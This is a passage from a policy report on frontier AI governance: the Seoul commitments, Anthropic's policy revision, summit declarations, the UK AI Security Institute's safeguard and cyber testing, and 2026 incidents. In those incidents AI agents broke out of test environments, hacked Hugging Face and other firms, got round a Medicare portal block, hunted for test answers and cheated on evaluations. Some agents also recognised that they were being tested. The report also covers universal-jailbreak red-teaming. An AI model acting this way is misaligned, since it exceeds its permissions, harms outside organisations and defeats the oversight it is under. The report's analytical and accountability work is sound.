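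Publishing a framework was also easier than meeting the rest of the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' safety promises, concluded shortly after the deadline that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of it. The group named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta had published a framework by then and xAI had published a draft.

The Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" covered both development and release, but only six of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. In total, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, while Cohere's had neither. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, although these were central to the Seoul promise.

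Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they accept may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that many of the commitments are too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

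Even a precise framework needs someone to check that the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders should do the checking, because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own rules. At the time, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on more than their frameworks. Mistral, which had promised a framework but not written one, failed and came last. xAI had written one and also failed, so a framework does not guarantee a passing grade. The third company to fail, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments.

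### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

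On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains this pledge. Its main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, Anthropic argues, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

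Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

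Some of the safeguards needed for future models may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate by this stage, but says they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

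In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also reports on the overall risk from its models. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective ones where the cost is comparable.

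The fullest independent assessment is Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying the release will not cause the same alarm. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

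Williams and Freund nevertheless came to favour the change more as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. The old pledge also allowed an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In 2024 it widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the commitment was binding.

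The exception means the change was smaller than the headlines suggested, but it also makes the original pledge look worse. For more than two years many people believed that Anthropic had bound itself, and, as Williams and Freund note, the company did not correct them. It also withdrew the pledge before anything forced it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

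Anthropic had made smaller revisions before. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the limit from three months to six. In May 2025, when it first applied a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Not every revision loosened the rules. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remains free to pause.

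Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to adopt its new policy, not even that of the British and South Korean governments, which had announced the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, it had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. No court or official can rule on whether the new policy is consistent with that promise. Anthropic now says the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation.

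### Paris and New Delhi: more subjects, fewer demands

The Paris summit in February 2025 no longer had "safety" in its title. France called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of the agenda to jobs, the environment, culture and AI in the public interest. Around sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

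The United States and Britain gave very different reasons for not signing the statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security. This left Britain, which had started the summit series, in the strange position of being outside an agreement that China had joined.

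India's AI Impact Summit, held in February 2026, concentrated on development and on access to AI for poorer countries. That partly met Chatham House's hope of a stronger voice for countries without much AI capacity. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the closing declaration. It contained no binding obligations, and an American official told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether. Companies made new voluntary promises about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but added nothing to the Seoul promise about when to stop.

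| Summit | Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Summit declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

None of these texts would have forced a government to act against its wishes, so the governments that refused to sign did so mostly because they did not want to be seen supporting them. New Delhi's text had the most signatures of the four summits, but a longer list of signatures does not mean a stronger agreement.

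Wilkinson and colleagues think better-designed summits would not fix this. The United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Their argument is convincing for binding limits on the most powerful models, and nothing the four summits produced contradicts it. It applies less to narrower kinds of cooperation, which Wilkinson and colleagues accept are possible and which the summits did produce.

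### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. He presented a draft at Seoul. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, ahead of New Delhi. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies.

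Chatham House suggested in 2023 that Britain's new institute might eventually lead to something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The safety report has come closer to that than anything else from the summits. The climate panel takes years to produce a report. Bengio's writers are much quicker, partly because they do not have to negotiate their conclusions with governments, but this also means that no government has to accept those conclusions.

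More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated experts to the panel that advises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). China is one of them, but the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, is not. The report brings China into a continuing discussion of frontier risks, which the Seoul Declaration failed to do.

There is evidence that people use the report, but it is hard to show that it has changed any government's policy. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how an AI crisis might start using three categories from the 2025 edition: malicious use, malfunction, and risks that arise as societies come to depend on AI. The 2026 edition cites the frameworks that companies such as Amazon, Naver and G42 wrote after Seoul, along with independent comparisons of them, so officials can look up what the companies have promised in one place.

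### The network of institutes and its joint tests

At Seoul the EU and the ten countries of the smaller group also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), and leaders agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its most practical work has been a series of joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same models and compare their methods.

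For the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented information that was not in a text it had been given. Small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the result. Two institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model in good faith, which makes it harder for governments to rely on each other's evaluations.

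Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The testers also had other AI models mark the answers, and compared their marks with those of human reviewers. The automated markers were more reliable in some languages than in others, so an automated test could give false reassurance about the languages that developers check least.

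The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's AISI led work on cybersecurity. The participants tested open and closed models on existing public tasks, but said they mainly wanted to study problems with the methods, not rank the models. The United States was the only founding member that did not take part in the second and third exercises. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

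These results are modest. The institutes did not decide whether any model was safe to release, and they did not need developers' cooperation in the first two exercises because the models' weights were public. Pre-deployment access still depends on separate agreements between institutes and companies. The network does give countries a better idea of how far they can trust one another's tests.

A meeting of leaders was useful for setting up the network and commissioning Bengio's report, since both needed several governments to agree at once. Only a summit was likely to get China and the United States to sign the same text in 2023, and the Paris date gave companies a deadline that several met with days to spare. But the joint tests needed engineers, translators and reviewers who were still working months after the summits, and the safety report needs a permanent secretariat, which AISI provides.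 Wilkinson and colleagues, who want the institutes to have formal powers to respond to crises, similarly find that governments respond better to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and expertise.

The Seoul commitments had a summit and a deadline but no comparable staff to follow them up. Most of what is known about compliance comes from METR, The Midas Project and researchers outside government. The UK government logged one update to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025, when it added more companies that had signed.

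## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement

The Seoul commitments left each developer to judge whether its own models were too dangerous. AISI can check some of those judgements because its staff test many of the same models. But they need the developer's permission, so AISI has to offer something that companies want.

### A technical team inside a ministry

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth began chairing the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher. Eleven months later the institute had more than 30, Hogarth wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024). AISI says it now has over 100 technical staff.

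Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models they test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team, and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest.

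The Star reports that staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is generous for the British civil service, but many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. The government gets people who know how a frontier company works, at the risk that some will later want jobs at the companies they have tested.

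AISI's budget is £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. AISI's budget is still less than the usual cost of an established safety regime, which is more than £100 million a year according to *Safety first?* (2024) from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. AISI also has priority use of Britain's public supercomputers, so it can run large experiments without asking a developer for computing power.

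No statute established AISI, so ministers can change its name or remit without new legislation. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says it is not a regulator. MPs have also found it hard to get a meeting with the institute. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, asking for one to be arranged urgently, almost two months after its first request.

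### What a government brings to the tests

According to AISI's founding document, only governments can run evaluations on national security. These evaluations require sensitive knowledge, much of which AISI gets from other parts of the state. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, and in 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ. The American institute also draws on other agencies. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency read records of what the model had done in the American hacking tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

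Some tests don't need secrets, however. The American hacking tests of o1 used 40 challenges from public competitions, so any company could have run them. The government's other advantages may matter as much. It has no model to sell, and it can see unreleased models from several rivals, which the companies can't easily show one another because of competition law and trade secrets. Anthropic can test Claude for longer and in more depth than AISI can, but it can't compare an unreleased Claude with an unreleased GPT.

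### One collaboration from agreement to publication

Between May and August 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT to make biological weapons. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

OpenAI entered the agreement voluntarily and decided what AISI could see. It gave AISI help that a real attacker would not have had. It provided prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. During testing, OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts and switched off some safeguards so that AISI could examine others separately.

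Testing began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, on dates OpenAI chose. The two teams met about once a week.

AISI's staff worked out how to attack the safeguards, but OpenAI's policies defined what counted as biological misuse. The testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests. They repeatedly probed a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it after each round.

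AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI decided what to do about them. It responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforces its policies or by retraining its classifiers, the smaller models that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the testing. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before that point.

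OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. AISI's own short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, credits the companies with giving it in-depth access and directs readers to their websites. The public therefore learned the results, including AISI's favourable opinion, from the companies being tested. There is good reason to keep the details of a jailbreak private, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts how serious the flaws were or whether OpenAI fixed all of them.

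### Testing capabilities: the o1 evaluation

AISI publishes more about its tests of what a model can do than about its tests of how well a model's safeguards hold. For the o1 evaluation, OpenAI gave the two institutes access for a limited period before release. Their staff tried the tests on a set of practice tasks, corrected problems with the prompts and software, and ran the full set. They then used the practice tasks to fix remaining bugs and ran everything again. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released the model on 5 December 2024, and published their report on 18 December, thirteen days after the release.

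AISI tested o1 on 47 hacking challenges. Other people had developed 15 of them publicly, and the other 32 were private, so they were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. With ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 79% of those at the level of a technically skilled non-expert, while the best older model solved 90%. At the next level, which AISI calls "cybersecurity apprentice", both solved 46%. On the 40 public challenges in the American test, o1 solved 45% and the best older model 35%. o1 therefore looked like an advance in the American test but possibly a step backward in the British one.

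A short test is more likely to understate a model's dangerous capabilities than to overstate them. The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested had trouble using software tools. The testers found ways round this, but thought a version better suited to tools might score higher. They also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it. They expected that ordinary users, with more time, would get better results from the model than they had.

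### The simulated network attack

AISI's testing drew far more attention in April 2026. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

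Earlier tests had mostly consisted of separate puzzles. A real cyberattack requires many steps in the right order, across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt.

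Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles in a separate set from the institute. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

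By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says AISI had at first reported two successes for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no previous model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

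Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would have about a one-in-four chance of finishing three or fewer, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. The gaps between the two versions of Mythos Preview, and between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could therefore be partly luck. A safer conclusion is that models from two companies could now finish an attack that none had finished before April.

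The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* goes further, describing the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But the April version had failed the industrial control test, although AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part.

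### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covered many evaluations, each of which shows only what one model could do in one month. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung called it "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far". AISI found that safeguards had improved and that its testers needed longer to find a universal jailbreak. But UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and that the level of protection varied between companies. This variation is especially useful to know because a developer can hardly blame its weak safeguards on the state of the science if a rival's model is much harder to misuse.

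In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

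AISI also tests open-weight models, for which it needs no agreement. In July 2026 it reported that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous capability through pre-deployment access may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar capability. AISI cautioned that its comparison did not show whether open models would catch up as quickly with the recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

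### The record of access

The companies' promise of access was loose at first. In June 2023 Sunak said that leading developers had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", the New Statesman reported. The testing statement at Bletchley in November went a little further. Sunak announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", and Hogarth later summarised the statement as an agreement to collaborate on safety evaluations. Neither Sunak nor Hogarth specified in these statements which models the promise covered, how long before release companies had to hand them over, or how much they had to show.

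In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

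Hogarth was more positive in May 2024, writing that AISI had already tested one frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since AISI would have needed only one company's cooperation to test one model. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because unreleased models are confidential and AISI did not name the one it had tested.

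Access improved after Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. NIST, the institute's parent agency, announced that the institute planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with AISI. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the three companies that had reportedly held back in the spring. The agreements with their home government seem to have made it easier for them to work with Britain, although the companies may also have needed time to arrange the testing.

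Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that campaign groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its testing commitments because of a new way of releasing models. AISI announced a wider research partnership with the company in December 2025 and another partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

Parliament has had little success in checking companies' overall record of giving AISI access to their models. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models equivalent to what Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers are more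 open when the news is good. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among the very few organisations able to examine Mythos and Fable before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

On 3 August 2026, Narayan told Sandle of Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. This is plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have all worked with AISI repeatedly. It is harder to check for xAI and Meta, because the government has not published a list. "Access" can mean anything from a few days of sending prompts to months of work with a company's internal tools. It was also voluntary, and about five weeks after Narayan's statement, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic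 had declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

### What the findings changed

There is good evidence that AISI's findings have changed developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a stronger case than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several versions of the classifiers that detect attempts to misuse Claude, descriptions of how they worked, and models with different levels of protection. The testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the underlying weakness because it decided that patching this one jailbreak would not be enough.

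Both companies have an interest in advertising their cooperation, and NIST confirms the improvements mainly by referring readers to the companies' own posts. But Anthropic's admission that a flaw was serious enough to require a redesign is fairly credible, because the company gains little by making it. AISI's testers have continued to find new flaws. In spring 2026 they took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice, according to The Star. The testers share such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

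Companies can fix flaws quickly once they know about them. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but appears to have found these flaws only after the release.

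A delayed release would be stronger evidence of influence, because a delay is a much greater sacrifice for a developer than a fix. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a delay in its account of the 2025 work, and no public account seems to show that AISI's findings delayed any other model. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from the public, but it announced that decision before AISI published anything about the model. AISI may have influenced such decisions privately. The UK government says that AISI's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example.

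These changes also affected the protections around the models more than the models themselves. A better classifier makes it harder for a member of the public to get dangerous help from ChatGPT or Claude, but it does not remove the capability and would offer no protection if someone stole the model's weights.

### Whether the tests can show that a model is safe

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the most developed criticism of AISI's approach in May 2024, after speaking to dozens of people who work on evaluations. It argued that tests of this kind cannot show that an AI system is safe, for three reasons:

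1. Developers can manipulate the tests, by training a model on the questions or by choosing the tests it will do well on. The available methods are also especially poor at detecting harm to minority groups.
2. A company may change a model after the test. Small changes can have unpredictable effects on its behaviour and even override its safety features, so a good result for one version may say little about the version people use.
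3. Safety depends on how people use a product. Engineers who test an aircraft engine know roughly what conditions it will face, but a general-purpose model might end up giving medical advice or screening job applicants.

AISI accepts much of this. Its founding document warns that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that its safeguards work. It describes them as an early warning system, not a "pass/fail test". In the o1 report, the two institutes told readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested a version without all the safeguards that OpenAI planned to add, so the tests could not establish whether the full set worked.

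Some of the criticism is out of date. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that companies usually let testers only send prompts to a finished model. A year later OpenAI and Anthropic were providing unreleased safeguards, internal documents and models without their usual protections. Repeated testing also reduces the problem of models changing after they are tested, since AISI can examine later versions. The third objection still mostly holds, because AISI mainly tests models and their safeguards, not what happens when a hospital or an employer uses them.

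AISI's own research has since revealed further difficulties with testing. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff had also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it, despite the testers' initial countermeasures. A model may therefore recognise that it is being tested, a problem the White House Accord's auditors also face. The tests can also be dangerous. Agents with internet access took unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

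Another problem is that these tests have no common standard. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the differences between British and American methods, even while submitting models to both. The conflicting o1 results suggest that the companies have a point. But two different tests can catch problems that either would miss alone, and they are harder for a developer to prepare for than one.

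The main disagreement is about what should follow from an imperfect test. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing means little unless someone can block a dangerous model, and it compared the voluntary system to letting drug companies set the standards for their own medicines. That goes too far, because OpenAI and Anthropic fixed serious flaws without legal compulsion, and their users are safer for it. But a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw in its safeguards, such as avoiding a scandal. The argument for legal powers is stronger where acting on a finding would mean giving up revenue or letting a rival get ahead, because cooperation over jailbreaks is weak evidence of what a developer would do in that situation.

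In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that it still relied on companies' cooperation and had too little connection to regulators who could act, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute proposed a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm.

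## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what governments were told

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems. The companies had not intended this, and most of the agents were being tested on their hacking ability. AISI's work had mainly shown how developers respond when a friendly tester finds a flaw in private. These incidents were real intrusions into outsiders' systems, and the developers largely decided for themselves when to tell the victims, governments and the public.

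### What the agents did

The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test environment had no direct access to the internet, but the agents found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. They also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code.

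OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which showed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised this.

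Irregular's tests led to similar breaches by Google's and Meta's models. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one case it guessed the password of a real firm with the same name as the fictional company in the test. Google said the model had stopped on its own each time. Much less is known about Meta's case. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives only Meta's assurance that its model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

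The Australian case began with a research task, not a hacking test. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got round the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australian ministers called the impact relatively minor.

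### Who knew, and when

| Case | Access | Developer knew | Notice to victim or government | Public account | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Google says it told both, but no date is public | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
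| Meta | No public date | Late July at the latest | No public date | Before 18 September | Meta |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | 12 August at the latest | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian prime minister |

The next table shows the delays calculated from these dates, except for Meta, whose dates are too vague. The delays for Anthropic and Google are ranges because their earliest breaches could have happened on any day of the month.

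| Case | Access to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to notice | Access to public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 10 days (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Google | About 7 to 13 weeks | Unknown | 110 to 140 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 98 days |

Most of Anthropic's delay, and more than half of the delay before Australia heard from OpenAI, passed before the companies noticed the breaches. The victims often missed them too. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected its models. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without the company's email.

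On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not say who was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

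In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August but did not report it for another 29 days. Kwon told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to share partial information. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, so it had a lot to investigate. But a short warning would have let the agency start fixing the portal.

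Australians usually put the total delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The agent got in on 19 June Australian time, so the delay was 83 days by the Australian calendar.

The Australian government was also slow to respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI wrote to a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day. They opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent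 got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Marles says Altman did not mention the breach, which OpenAI's security team had known about for roughly three weeks. Altman may not have known about it. Convening power is supposed to get governments private meetings with the heads of companies, but this meeting did not give the government the information it needed.

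### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

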